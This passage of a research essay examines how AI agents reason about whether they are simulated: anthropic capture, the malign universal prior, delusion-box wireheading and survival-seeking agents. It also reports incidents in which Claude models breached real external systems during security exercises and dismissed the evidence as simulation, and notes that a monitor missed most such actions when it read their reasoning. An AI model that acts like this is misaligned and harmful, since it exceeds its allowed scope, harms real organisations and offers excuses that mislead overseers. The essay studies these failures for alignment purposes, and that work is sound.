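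Observation calibration covers more cases. If one judges each way of deciding by its average result, the best policy wins by definition. But the policy chooser needs a prior to find that policy, and the problem as defined does not supply one. Calibration is also a lot to require of real agents, who are often wrong about their situation. Lewis, who defended causal decision theory, thought a theory of rational choice should also advise people who lack full self-knowledge.

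### Disagreements that remain

The views recommend different acts in counterfactual mugging, even when everyone has accurate beliefs. If Omega predicts your choice from interviews with your friends, an agent that locates itself keeps the $100, while an updateless agent pays. Cooper and colleagues mention that the views could agree if you identify with anything that is sure to act as you do, because you might then be located in the prediction. An agent that does this could pay Omega on causal grounds, but it would have to think that it might be a summary of some interviews, which is much harder to believe than that it might be a simulation.

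The "best policy" can be defined causally or evidentially. Cooper and colleagues define it evidentially, by what one should expect of the world given that the agent has that policy. Suppose the predictor examined your DNA at birth. If you reason causally and choose a policy at any later time, you will choose to take both boxes, because your choice comes too late to affect the prediction. Causal and evidential reasoners who choose policies instead of acts will therefore agree only if they imagine choosing before the predictor has looked.

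## When the agent acts for a world it is not in

The simulator in the warehouse example runs the robot's program for no particular reason, but someone might also run copies of the robot to change what it does in the warehouse. The robot receives a camera image that fits the warehouse and every copy equally well. Its way of locating itself favours the copies, so it concludes that it is probably in a simulation and outputs whatever would be best there. If it is really the robot in the warehouse, it moves real boxes based on what would be best in a simulation that its motors can't affect.

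Researchers have names for particular forms of this failure but no general term. It can be called *world-abandonment*, when an agent stops acting for the world its outputs affect because it believes it is elsewhere. This can happen even if the agent's world model is accurate. If 10,000 copies exist and every run concludes that it is a copy, 10,000 runs are right, and only the run with real boxes is wrong.

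### A safeguard that anyone can use

One form of the idea began as a way to control an AI. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation may try to behave as its simulators would like, in the hope of a reward. Nick Bostrom calls this anthropic capture. It would be useful if the AI imagined its simulators as people who wanted it to behave well.

Other simulators could use the same method. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers an AI that is supposed to find its programmers, work out what they really want, and do it. The AI identifies its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could run so many copies of this AI that the most likely cause of the keystrokes would be a simulation. The superintelligence could then decide who the "programmers" were and what they wanted. Yudkowsky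 credits Paul Christiano with noticing the security problem and Rolf Nelson with a narrower precedent, in which a friendly AI would use simulations to influence an unfriendly one.

According to Yudkowsky, the attack should work by default if the AI reasons about what causes its sensations, if it expects distant superintelligences to want influence over its part of the universe and to take account of how it would model them, and if its goals depend on beliefs about its surroundings that someone could manipulate. No signal has to travel between the AI and the superintelligences, because the AI's prediction that the copies exist is enough to change its behaviour.

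Ideally, the superintelligence would get the AI to expect the copies without having to run them. But a reply on Arbital, a website that hosts Yudkowsky's text, points out that an AI with a good model of the superintelligence would recognize a bluff. Simulating an early AI also takes very little compute. The superintelligence would therefore probably run the copies, which would make the AI's belief in them true, so a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove it.

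An AI can fail in this way even if it only makes forecasts. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes a story in which humans, in a dispute with their alien neighbours, ask an honest Oracle whether their president, looking back in ten years, will approve of having gone to war or of having given in. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that short simulations of such moments take little compute, so there may be millions of them for every real one, probably run to influence oracles. It estimates that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to the humans'. Such simulators would show the president approving if the Oracle advised giving in, so the Oracle predicts approval for giving in, and the humans surrender territory they could have kept.

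### Ten thousand copies at one per cent

Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone simulates 10,000 copies of the warehouse robot, each with the same camera image as the original. The simulator's owner wants the robot to leave its loading door open overnight. Leaving the door open loses $V$ in stolen stock in the unsimulated warehouse and gains $v$ in each copy, perhaps because the owner adds stock to the simulated shelves. Keeping the door shut is worth 0 everywhere.

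Under SIA, the robot's chance of being a copy is

$$\frac{0.01\cdot10{,}000}{0.99\cdot1+0.01\cdot10{,}001}=\frac{100}{101}\approx99\%.$$

If the reference class contains only these runs, SSA leaves the chance that the copies exist at 1%. The robot's chance of being one of them is then $0.01\cdot\tfrac{10{,}000}{10{,}001}$, just under 1%.

A policy of leaving the door open loses $V$ for certain and has a 1% chance of gaining $v$ ten thousand times, so its expected value is $100v-V$. The robot should comply if $100v$ exceeds $V$. The pairings of belief and decision theory give the following results.

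| How the robot decides | Its chance of being a copy | It leaves the door open if |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | none needed | 100*v* > *V* |
| SIA, causal | 99% | 100*v* > *V* |
| SSA, evidential | 1% | 100*v* > *V* |
| SSA, causal | 1% | *v* > 99*V* (roughly) |
| SIA, evidential | 99% | 9,900*v* > *V* (roughly) |

A robot can leave the door open in exactly the same cases whether it is 99% sure it is a copy or 99% sure it isn't. A low probability of being simulated therefore gives it little protection, and an agent that chooses a policy can give up its stock without considering where it is. If $V$ is 1,000 boxes and $v$ is 20, the best policy is to comply, since 2,000 is more than 1,000.

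Whether $v$ is 20 depends on the robot's goal. If a simulated box counts a tenth as much as a real one, $v$ is 2 and the door stays shut. If simulated boxes count for nothing, $v$ is 0 however many copies there are. Choosing a policy replaces the question of where the agent is with the question of what it values, but does not by itself prevent the failure.

The causal robot with SSA is much harder to influence, but only while the copies are unlikely to exist. If the simulator's owner could prove that the copies were running, SSA would also put the chance of being a copy at 10,000 in 10,001. The robot would then comply whenever $10{,}000v$ exceeded $V$.

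Adlam denies that the robot has to be nearly certain of being a copy even then. One argument for near-certainty starts from the case where nobody with the robot's experiences is a simulation, so the robot can be certain that it isn't one. On this argument, the robot should also be almost certain that it isn't one if almost nobody is, and almost certain that it is a copy if nearly everyone is. Adlam replies that the certainty in the first case comes from an impersonal fact, that simulations cannot have these experiences. It involves no belief about which run the robot is, so it doesn't support near-certainty in cases where that is the only open question. If Adlam is right, the robot may have no definite probability of being a copy, but it can still compare $100v$ with $V$.

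### Why short programs may favour simulators

The number of copies matters much less under UDASSA, which gives more weight to places with shorter addresses, so 10,000 similar copies together count roughly as much as one. Unless the simulator is easier to pick out than the warehouse, the robot's chance of being a copy is about 1%. But the simulator's owner could instead run one copy at a very short address. If that address were 20 bits shorter than the warehouse camera's, the copy would count about a million times as much, and the robot's chance of being the copy would rise to 99.99%.

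Christiano argued in 2016 that something like this might happen with the universal distribution used in Solomonoff induction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the case in detail. Some very short programs generate whole universes. Xu guesses that it takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify a universe with intelligent inhabitants and a rule for reading off its output, such as "report this cell at these times". If the inhabitants work out which cells are easiest to specify, they can control what appears there. They could perfectly predict the robot's camera images for years and then, before an important decision, write something that leads the robot to act as they wish.

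For this to matter, their program has to compete with the honest one, which generates our universe and reads the robot's camera. The honest program needs a long address to pick out the camera because the universe contains a vast number of things it could read. The simulators would ignore nearly all of them, because they want to influence only important decisions by someone whose version of the universal distribution gives their own universe a high weight. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough. The first restriction saves the simulators' program about 20 to 30 bits and the second about 10. Together they favour the simulators by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, before accounting for any extra bits their program needs to describe their own universe.

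Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, blames observer rules more than Solomonoff induction for the problem. She imagines someone who wakes with no memories in a circle of wizards, who have summoned this "Holy One" to save their world. The Holy One soon understands the world's laws but keeps wondering why she is herself and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. The simulation hypothesis explains nothing about those laws, but it explains very well why she is the Holy One, since simulators would focus on whoever is about to make an important decision. An agent whose hypotheses must include an observer rule has to explain who it is as well as what the world is like, and hypotheses about simulators explain who it is with little added complexity.

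The same argument would be much less convincing to the milkmaid, because few simulators would bother to simulate her. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet the Oracle has given away asks why anyone would simulate him in such detail just to influence an oracle. The Oracle accepts that this would be a good point if he existed. So the people who rely on an AI may have good reason to believe they are not in a simulation, while the AI has good reason to believe it is.

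If an agent is wherever its computation runs, the simulators have no observer rule to shorten. An infra-Bayesian physicalist robot would leave the chance that the copies exist at 1%. Kosoy suspects that two such agents would always come to agree about the world, though she has not proved it. The robot's goal could still lead it to comply. If the goal concerns computations, identical simulations count only once, so with 10,000 identical copies the robot complies only if $v$ exceeds $100V$. But the simulator's owner could vary something outside the camera's view from copy to copy, such as the number of boxes in a back room. The copies would then be different computations, and the condition for complying would again be $100v>V$.

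### How much the malign prior argument proves

Solomonoff induction's total loss is guaranteed to exceed the honest program's by at most that program's length in bits, which seems to rule out lasting deception. Another review of Xu's essay infers that, given enough data, simulators cannot keep any influence over Solomonoff induction's predictions. The reviewer adds that the guarantee fails if the world depends on the predictor's own outputs, as it does for AIXI.

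Even where the guarantee holds, the simulators can still tell one well-timed lie. Suppose their program has a billion times the weight of the honest one and predicts accurately until one night, when it predicts that leaving the door open will do no harm. If thieves then empty the warehouse, the predictor has lost about 30 bits, well below the 380 the guarantee allows if the honest program is 380 bits long. The theft refutes the simulators' program, but too late to save the stock. If the lie is instead about what would happen with the door shut, a robot that leaves it open never finds out.

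In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions whether the simulators could plan any of this. The universal distribution is uncomputable, so nobody inside a computable universe can simulate someone who uses it exactly. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that generates an entire universe to predict one camera's output is extremely slow. The simulators could therefore influence the universal distribution, but not the practical methods whose use they could foresee. A commenter answers that a rough understanding may be enough, since one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without cloning the government and the other nine experts. This is a fair reply, but the case for any real AI still depends on details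 of its method that neither side supplies.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Cole Wyeth, who once thought the argument was mistaken, now takes it more seriously. Solomonoff induction assigns low probability to its inputs coming from a computer that is making predictions. When it runs inside a robot, it therefore treats its true situation as unlikely, which gives the simulators a chance to influence its predictions. Wyeth compares this to a person reasoning that they were so unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock that a thinking creator must have arranged it, and that they had better find out what He wants. Wyeth still suspects that the universal distribution is not malign in practice. For the argument to hold, the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power,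 and contain people who care about influencing other universes. Our own universe would have to be computable, and someone in it would have to be able to reason about theirs.

An agent might also learn from experience that nobody is interfering. Christiano argues on Arbital that after wrongly predicting a hundred times that it is in a simulation, an AI ought to learn that such predictions are generally wrong. He thinks the damage can be limited if the errors are few and people correct them, although many prediction systems could make the same error at once.

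Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, describes how simulators could prevent such learning. They could stop each simulation soon after intervening and start a new one from a later moment when nothing had yet gone wrong. The agent's uneventful past would then fit the simulations as well as it fits reality. Wyeth replies that short descriptions can pick out only a limited number of moments, so these moments become rarer as history goes on. The agent should therefore eventually stop expecting interventions. He says this could take many years, and that the agent would remain most suspicious around important decisions.

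### Refusing to think about simulators

Yudkowsky recommends that designers of almost any AI try to stop it from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. Christiano considers this futile for a sophisticated system, since people come up with these scenarios easily. A commenter on Kosoy's review suggests making such reasoning unpleasant for the AI and having it stop and ask whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy answers that an AI that stops at every small conflict will never do anything, but that if it ignores small conflicts, the hypotheses about simulators will escape the check because they seem overwhelmingly more likely than the truth.

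An agent can also think about the simulators and refuse to cooperate, which works well against threats. Suppose that each copy loses $v$ if it keeps the door shut. If the owner runs the copies whatever the robot's policy is, the robot loses $100v$ on average by keeping the door shut and $V$ by opening it. But if the owner threatens only robots that would give in, a robot that never gives in loses nothing. Refusing works less well against offers. If each copy gains $v$ by opening the door, a robot that refuses gives up $100v-V$, whatever it thinks of the owner's motives.

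A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes a defence of this kind, and another objects that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory. To the agent, a hypothesis about simulators is just a belief about the world. The agent can refuse to give in to a threat only if it recognises it as one, and under a captured prior, the same demand may look like an ordinary fact, such as a fire that will start unless someone opens the door.

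### Weighing places by what the agent can affect

Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask the Oracle for a probability. A decision in the unsimulated world may settle the future of many planets, while the same decision in a simulation that takes few resources to run affects only what its owners have chosen to simulate. An agent that cares about total consequences should therefore weigh each place by its importance as well as its likelihood. Matolcsi considers it quite likely that he is himself in a short simulation and will see a message of thanks in the sky when he finishes writing, but he would not bet $100 on it, because money is worth almost nothing in a simulation that is about to end.

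In the warehouse example, this means estimating $v$ and $V$ honestly. If the real stock is worth a million times what a copy could gain, $100v$ is far less than $V$, so the robot keeps the door shut even if it is 99% sure that it is a copy. This is probably the most useful of the defences, and a policy chooser applies it automatically.

The defence fails if the simulators can make $v$ large, and Matolcsi notes that they could do this by rewarding simulated beings in their own, perhaps much larger, universe. He answers that real decisions in that larger universe would matter more still. But this gives the robot another reason to attend to somewhere other than the warehouse, which does not help its owner. The defence is also hard to apply to selfish agents, because each copy may care as much about its own reward as the original does about its own. Matolcsi has no good answer for selfish agents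 and suspects that the ordinary notion of selfishness is incoherent.

An agent that is still learning its goal faces a further problem. Yudkowsky's AI gets its goal from whoever is causing its keystrokes, so simulators can change both what it thinks is likely and what it thinks is important. It therefore has no fixed scale on which to compare $v$ and $V$.

### Tying the goal to one world

If the robot's goal mentions only the unsimulated warehouse, $v$ is 0 and the robot can only lose by complying. Such a goal is hard to write. If the engineers write "protect the stock in the warehouse where you are", every simulated copy applies this to its own simulated warehouse. The phrase then refers to a different place in each run, and the robot again has to estimate which run it is in. If they write "protect the stock that your programmers own", the simulators can add programmers who own the simulated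 stock, and the robot has the same problem.

The instruction "Protect the stock in the warehouse that nobody is simulating" works better. A copy that follows it knows that its own door makes no difference to the goal, so every run can act as though it were the original. But the robot must then be able to recognise a simulation in its world model. If the engineers' own world turned out to be a simulation, the robot would conclude that their warehouse had never mattered either.

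### Telling reality from a built environment

*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a capable AI would easily recognise that it was in the real world. The real world is large enough to explain where the AI came from and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its laws are simple and do not look like those of a video game with an AI attached. If the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion human-level trades might follow within a day, which its operators could hardly fake.

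*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* argues the opposite. An AI perceives its surroundings only through a stream of bits, and according to the paper, someone could in principle make this stream identical in simulation and reality. Developers already test AI agents that cannot tell a test from deployment, so these agents have reason to be uncertain where they are, even if they understand the general situation perfectly.

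These claims conflict less than they seem to. A company using anthropic capture to control its AI has to build the simulation with the resources humans have, and an AI cleverer than the builders may well notice the flaws. This is a serious objection to using anthropic capture as a safeguard, but it does not apply to a superintelligence with the resources of a galaxy, which could simulate physics in enough detail to pass all these checks. The book's supplement says that an AI might worry a little about such simulators, but that there is no reason to think they would care what it does to humans.

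That objection is about what the simulators want, and it bears on $v$. Suppose the robot thinks some simulators would reward an open door and others would reward a shut one by the same amount. If the two are equally likely, the expected rewards cancel and only $V$ matters. If the split is 51 to 49, opening the door gains $2v$ on balance instead of $100v$, so the robot complies only if $2v$ exceeds $V$. Xu doubts the rewards would cancel so completely, because different simulators care about different decisions, and weights fall off so quickly with complexity that a single simple universe might have most of the influence over any one decision. Even 100 equally influential groups need not cancel out, since each could try to exert influence with a probability of 1% and otherwise leave it to the others.

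### When complying is a mistake

Leaving the door open can be the right choice given the robot's goal. If that goal gives simulated stock its full value, and there is a 1% chance of 10,000 copies, the robot best serves its goal by complying whenever $100v$ exceeds $V$. The warehouse's owner has good reason to be angry at whoever gave the robot that goal, not at the robot. Even a complete and correct list of the runs, with what each would gain or lose, would not change the robot's decision.

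Other robots would change their decision if they had the list. A robot that cares only about real stock, but plans for the single most likely account of its surroundings, treats the warehouse as simulated because the odds are 99 to 1. It then ignores the only case where anything it cares about is at stake. If $V$ is 1,000 and $v$ is 1, an evidential reasoner with SIA opens the door, although by its own goal the policy loses 900 on average. A robot that follows the simulators because their address is 20 bits shorter is also mistaken, unless it can explain why short addresses should matter to its goal.

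An updateless agent is harder to judge when its simulators exist only in worlds that the evidence has ruled out. In *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* (2025), Wyeth argues that such an agent may accept a "tax" in our universe to benefit universes that its designers know are not ours. He regards this as a failure of alignment and calls UDT malign in about the same sense as the Solomonoff prior. He prefers an agent that learns at least as much about the world as its designers know before it makes binding commitments.

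The discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT* contains a similar worry, that an updateless agent with a broad prior will obey the random commands of "imaginary Gods". A reply points out that an ordinary Bayesian could likewise avoid apples all its life, in the hope that a God who never intervenes will reward it after death. Both agents need a sensible prior. But if a God had promised to part the sea yesterday and the sea did not part, the Bayesian could stop obeying, while the updateless agent might continue for the sake of the world where it did.

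Whether continuing to pay is a mistake depends on what the prior's weights represent. If they represent ignorance about which world is real, an agent that cares only about the real world gets nothing for its payments once it knows which world that is. If they represent how much the agent cares about each possible world, the payments buy something it values. Wyeth writes that "we only care about this universe", and designers who agree have good reason not to build an agent whose weights represent how much it cares about each possible world.

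## When the goal decides where the agent thinks it is

The simulator's owner has to influence the robot from outside, by running copies of it, but the robot's own goal can also distort its view of where it is. Suppose the goal is to end the day in a warehouse with full shelves, and the robot uses its camera image to tell which warehouse it is in. It could fill the shelves, or it could hang a photograph of a full warehouse in front of the lens. It could also decide that the half-empty shelves it sees belong to a simulation, and conclude that the real ones are full.

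If the robot hangs the photograph or explains the shelves away, its view of where it is comes to depend on what would serve its goal instead of on the evidence. *Means-end capture* is a working label for this failure, not an established term. Two existing terms cover parts of it, though neither is specifically about location: wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the signal that measures its success, and motivated reasoning, in which a person weighs evidence by whether he likes the conclusion. Anthropic capture differs in that somebody else supplies the copies that mislead the agent.

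A simple test catches the robot that explains its shelves away. If its evidence $o$ stays the same and only its goal $g$ changes, its probability for each location $\ell$ should not move:

$$P(\ell\mid o,g)=P(\ell\mid o).$$

(The exception is a goal that is itself evidence of where the agent is. A robot instructed to win a game, for example, is probably in a game.) The robot with the photograph may pass this test, since its conclusion follows from the image, but its goal determined which image it used.

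The definitions in *Agents over Cartesian world models* place each fault in a different function. The agent picks an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $e'$, and observe$(e',a)$ produces an observation $o$. The function orient$(o,i)$ combines $o$ with the agent's internal state $i$ to produce the next internal state. Because observe takes the action as an input, the agent can directly alter what it sees, as well as the world. A goal stored in the internal state can affect how the agent interprets what it sees, because orient takes that state as an input.

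### The delusion box

Before their work on agents that the environment computes, Ring and Orseau examined what agents do when they can rewrite their own input, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and an inner environment. Each action combines an ordinary action for the inner environment with a program $d_t$ for the box. If the inner environment outputs $o^e_t$, the agent receives $d_t(o^e_t)$. The box starts with a program that passes everything through unchanged, and the inner environment cannot read the program the agent puts there.

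Four kinds of agent face the box.

| Agent | What it tries to get | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, as soon as possible | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as possible | Not consistently |

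The reward of the reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is an example, arrives as part of its input, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1. Let $P$ be its probability that a box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if everything goes perfectly in the worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

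$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If it expects an average reward of one half, it needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent can need much less certainty. Its goal refers only to observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and forging the observations takes three, the agent prefers forgery once the probability it assigns to the box exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself a sequence so repetitive that it never makes a wrong prediction.

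The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by doing this. It seeks surprise, but it wrote the box's program, so the output gives it no information about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue for these results and prove them only where possible. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

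None of these agents has to be deceived about where it is. The reinforcement-learner can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its input alone, so it may know its surroundings perfectly well. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the rest of the input too, and Ring and Orseau say that they blind themselves to the real world. Whether this also changes the agent's location depends on what the agent takes itself to be. If it takes itself to be a body, it would see the box as a kind of blindfold that leaves it where it was. If it takes itself to be a stream of sensations, it is wherever its input places it, so controlling the input lets it change its location.

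An agent that can be harmed has a reason to keep observing the world. In a second set-up, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best reinforcement-learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The goal-seeker needs real information to stay safe, so it may find a safe state before it uses the box. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways to reach such a state.

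### Winning the lottery by making copies

An agent can also try to change what it will see without touching its input. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a person who runs as a computer program, buys a lottery ticket and suspends the program just before the draw. If the ticket loses, the program resumes. If it wins, the computer makes a huge number of copies of the program, wakes them for ten seconds to see the winning screen, and then merges them back into one.

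Yudkowsky's ticket has odds of a billion to one, and the computer makes a trillion copies. The result is the same for a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance and a million copies. Counting observers after the draw gives a probability of having won of

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{1000}\cdot1{,}000{,}000}{\tfrac{1}{1000}\cdot1{,}000{,}000+\tfrac{999}{1000}\cdot1}\approx99.9\%.$$

This is how SIA counts. SSA would leave the chance at 1 in 1,000 if winning and losing were two alternative worlds. But Yudkowsky specifies a quantum lottery, in which every ticket wins somewhere. If we picture this as 1,000 equal branches of one reality, they contain a million winners and 999 losers, and dividing the probability equally among them again gives a 99.9% chance of being a winner.

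Everyone else sees the ticket lose 999 times in 1,000. The program has not misread any evidence, and if counting observers is correct, it is right to expect the winning screen. Its goal has determined how many observers there are and where they are. Yudkowsky is reluctant to accept that a little computing power could produce this sort of private luck, but every alternative he considers has a drawback.

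Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that one should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This breaks the ordinary rules of probability. The result doesn't change between those times, so the probability of having won at fifteen seconds must be $1\cdot0.999+0\cdot0.001=0.999$, not 0.001. One could deny that copies add weight, but the program could then show each copy a slightly different scene and make them forget the difference before the merger. Or one could deny that anybody can expect to be himself in five seconds rather than Britney Spears. Yudkowsky finds that hard to believe, since he does not think he could jump off a cliff confident that somebody else would hit the ground.

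*Eliezer's Anthropic Trilemma* considers a different answer, that a person's future follows a single thread. The thread goes to winning or losing according to the ordinary chances at the draw, then to one of the copies at random at the copying. On this view, you should expect a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, because nearly all the winners resemble you but are not your future. This stops the trick for somebody looking ahead to the draw. It is less helpful to a program that has just woken and not yet looked at the screen, since the winners can't tell which of them is on the thread.

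Giving copies less weight would also stop the trick. Yudkowsky points out that splitting inside a quantum computer preserves the total weight, so a trillion copies would together count no more than the original did, but he sees no clear way to extend this to ordinary copying. UDASSA comes close, since a million similar copies together weigh about as much as one. But an agent could cheat in a new way if it could give its winning copies short addresses.

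If the agent skips the copying and simply redefines itself as whoever wins, that does not change what any of its future selves sees. In the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky imagines firmly resolving to care only about future selves who win, then waking up, looking at the losing numbers and wondering what went wrong. The resolution makes no difference to what those selves see even if other participants were right to answer that nothing is left to explain once one knows which people exist and what each of them sees.

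### Reading the evidence to suit the task

A goal can also affect how an agent interprets evidence it has not altered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained access to outside organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

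Only two of the four models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, explained what they found as a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated the machines it reached as part of the exercise but never called them simulated.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system by showing each of its tool outputs, on its own, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Otherwise, it described the evidence as part of the simulation (72%) or ignored the question (27%). The research model spent much longer investigating where it was. Separate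 instances took 66% of the evidence from that period as signs of the real internet, while the model's own reasoning at the time had treated 31% that way.

Part of this gap is justified, because the separate instances lacked the preceding context, and a model whose instructions describe a simulation should need more evidence that it is acting in the real world. But enough evidence should outweigh those instructions. Suppose they justify odds of 99 to 1 on a simulation, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs multiply the odds of reality by 128, making it the more likely hypothesis at 128 to 99. Mythos 5's run lasted more than 1,800 actions, which gave it many chances to see such signs. They would fail to favor reality only if the simulation were good enough to produce them all. The research model reached roughly this conclusion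 when it decided that it was inside a full replica of the internet.

Mythos 5's answers under questioning fit means-end capture better. The researchers interrupted a replay of the run and asked for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less, although it had received no new evidence about the target. At 5%, going ahead is worthwhile only if the harm to a real target would be less than 19 times the benefit of finishing the exercise. At 1%, the limit rises to 99 times. The researchers asked this follow-up question in all the cases where the model had admitted some possibility of real harm. In response, it claimed to be certain that the environment was simulated in 56% of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

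Some of the bias could also have a cause other than the goal. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would be a poor prior for a model that might be connected to real systems. It also does not explain why asking for a justification lowered the estimate.

### Did the stated location drive the acts?

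All of this assumes that what the model wrote about its location affected what it did. Anthropic's researchers tested this by resampling. They took the record of the run up to a chosen point, edited the evidence to make the surroundings look more real or more simulated, and ran the model several times from there.

When signs of reality were added just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. This suggests that the model may have been going to act that way regardless, and that the simulation was only its explanation.

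A separate incident provides similar evidence. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated that test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

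Location still mattered to Mythos 5. When the record was edited to include an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. An agent that goes ahead unless it is certain that its target is real would behave this way. Its belief about where it is would change its actions only when it was almost certain, and recklessness, Anthropic's other charge against the model, would describe it better than a distorted belief about location.

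The research model is a better candidate for means-end capture. Near the end of its run, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated. This is not conclusive, because the added statement might change the model's actions without first changing anything like a belief. When the evidence unambiguously showed that the targets were real, the model left them alone but always started searching for simulated ones.

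None of these experiments changes the goal while holding the evidence fixed, as the test for means-end capture requires. In the closest one, the research model had permission to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. This suggests that pressure to finish the task contributed to what the model did when it lacked that permission, but the experiment didn't measure where the model thought it was.

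Anthropic's researchers also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 usually said the whole environment was a simulation, but in about a quarter of its harmful runs it accepted that the systems were real and decided the people were bots or actors. These rates are weak evidence of how often models mistake where they are, because a model that said it was in a simulation was right. They are also probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

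Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated. The September assessment withdrew that explanation because it had relied on what the models said they believed. Correcting a model's belief won't prevent a repeat if the belief didn't cause the attacks. But a model's claim that it is in a simulation can mislead others even if it is only an excuse. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

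### Fixing the rule before consulting the goal

An obvious remedy is to make the agent work out where it is using a rule that has no access to its goal. In the Cartesian model, "orient" would receive the observation and only the parts of the internal state that do not encode the goal. Garrabrant's first condition for observing an event, that the agent's choice cannot affect it, could similarly guard against tampering. If the robot can hang a photograph of full shelves in front of its camera, the appearance of full shelves in the image fails this condition, so the robot should not treat that image as an observation of where it is.

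Something like this is feasible for language models, because the separate instances that judged each output without the surrounding task already come close to it. But they would also need to know what the instructions said about the environment, or they would ignore relevant evidence. A designer could give them that information without telling them the model's goal or what it has already done.

A complete separation is harder. An agent has to learn its observer rule from experience, so the designers can fix the method of learning in advance but not the result. *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* defines an agent's goals as events in its model of itself that are likely, but only if the agent acts to bring them about. Under that definition, removing the goals from the agent's model of itself would also remove part of its account of what it is and what it will do. At best,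 a designer could require that the goals not influence how the agent interprets its evidence.

The remedy doesn't help with the copying lottery. Even if the rule that counts observers is fixed years before the draw and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, the program can still arrange for the rule to give a favorable answer.

### Goals about the world

The delusion box attracts agents whose goals refer to their input. If the robot instead wants boxes to be on the shelves, forging the image achieves nothing, because its world model includes both the photograph and the half-empty shelves behind it. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, recommends applying the agent's utility function to its model of the environment in this way. He accepts that the model has to be accurate, but observes that a bad model causes simpler problems than wireheading, as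 when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself.

Under means-end capture, the goal itself can cause the model to be inaccurate, whereas that reply treats inaccuracy as a separate fault. An agent that judges success by its model of the world can benefit from a flattering model if its goal has any influence on how it builds one. In the Anthropic incidents, the task was to obtain a particular piece of information, which is at least partly a goal about the world, yet the AI model's reasoning about which world it was in was still biased. Goals about the world therefore also need the separation between goal and evidence.

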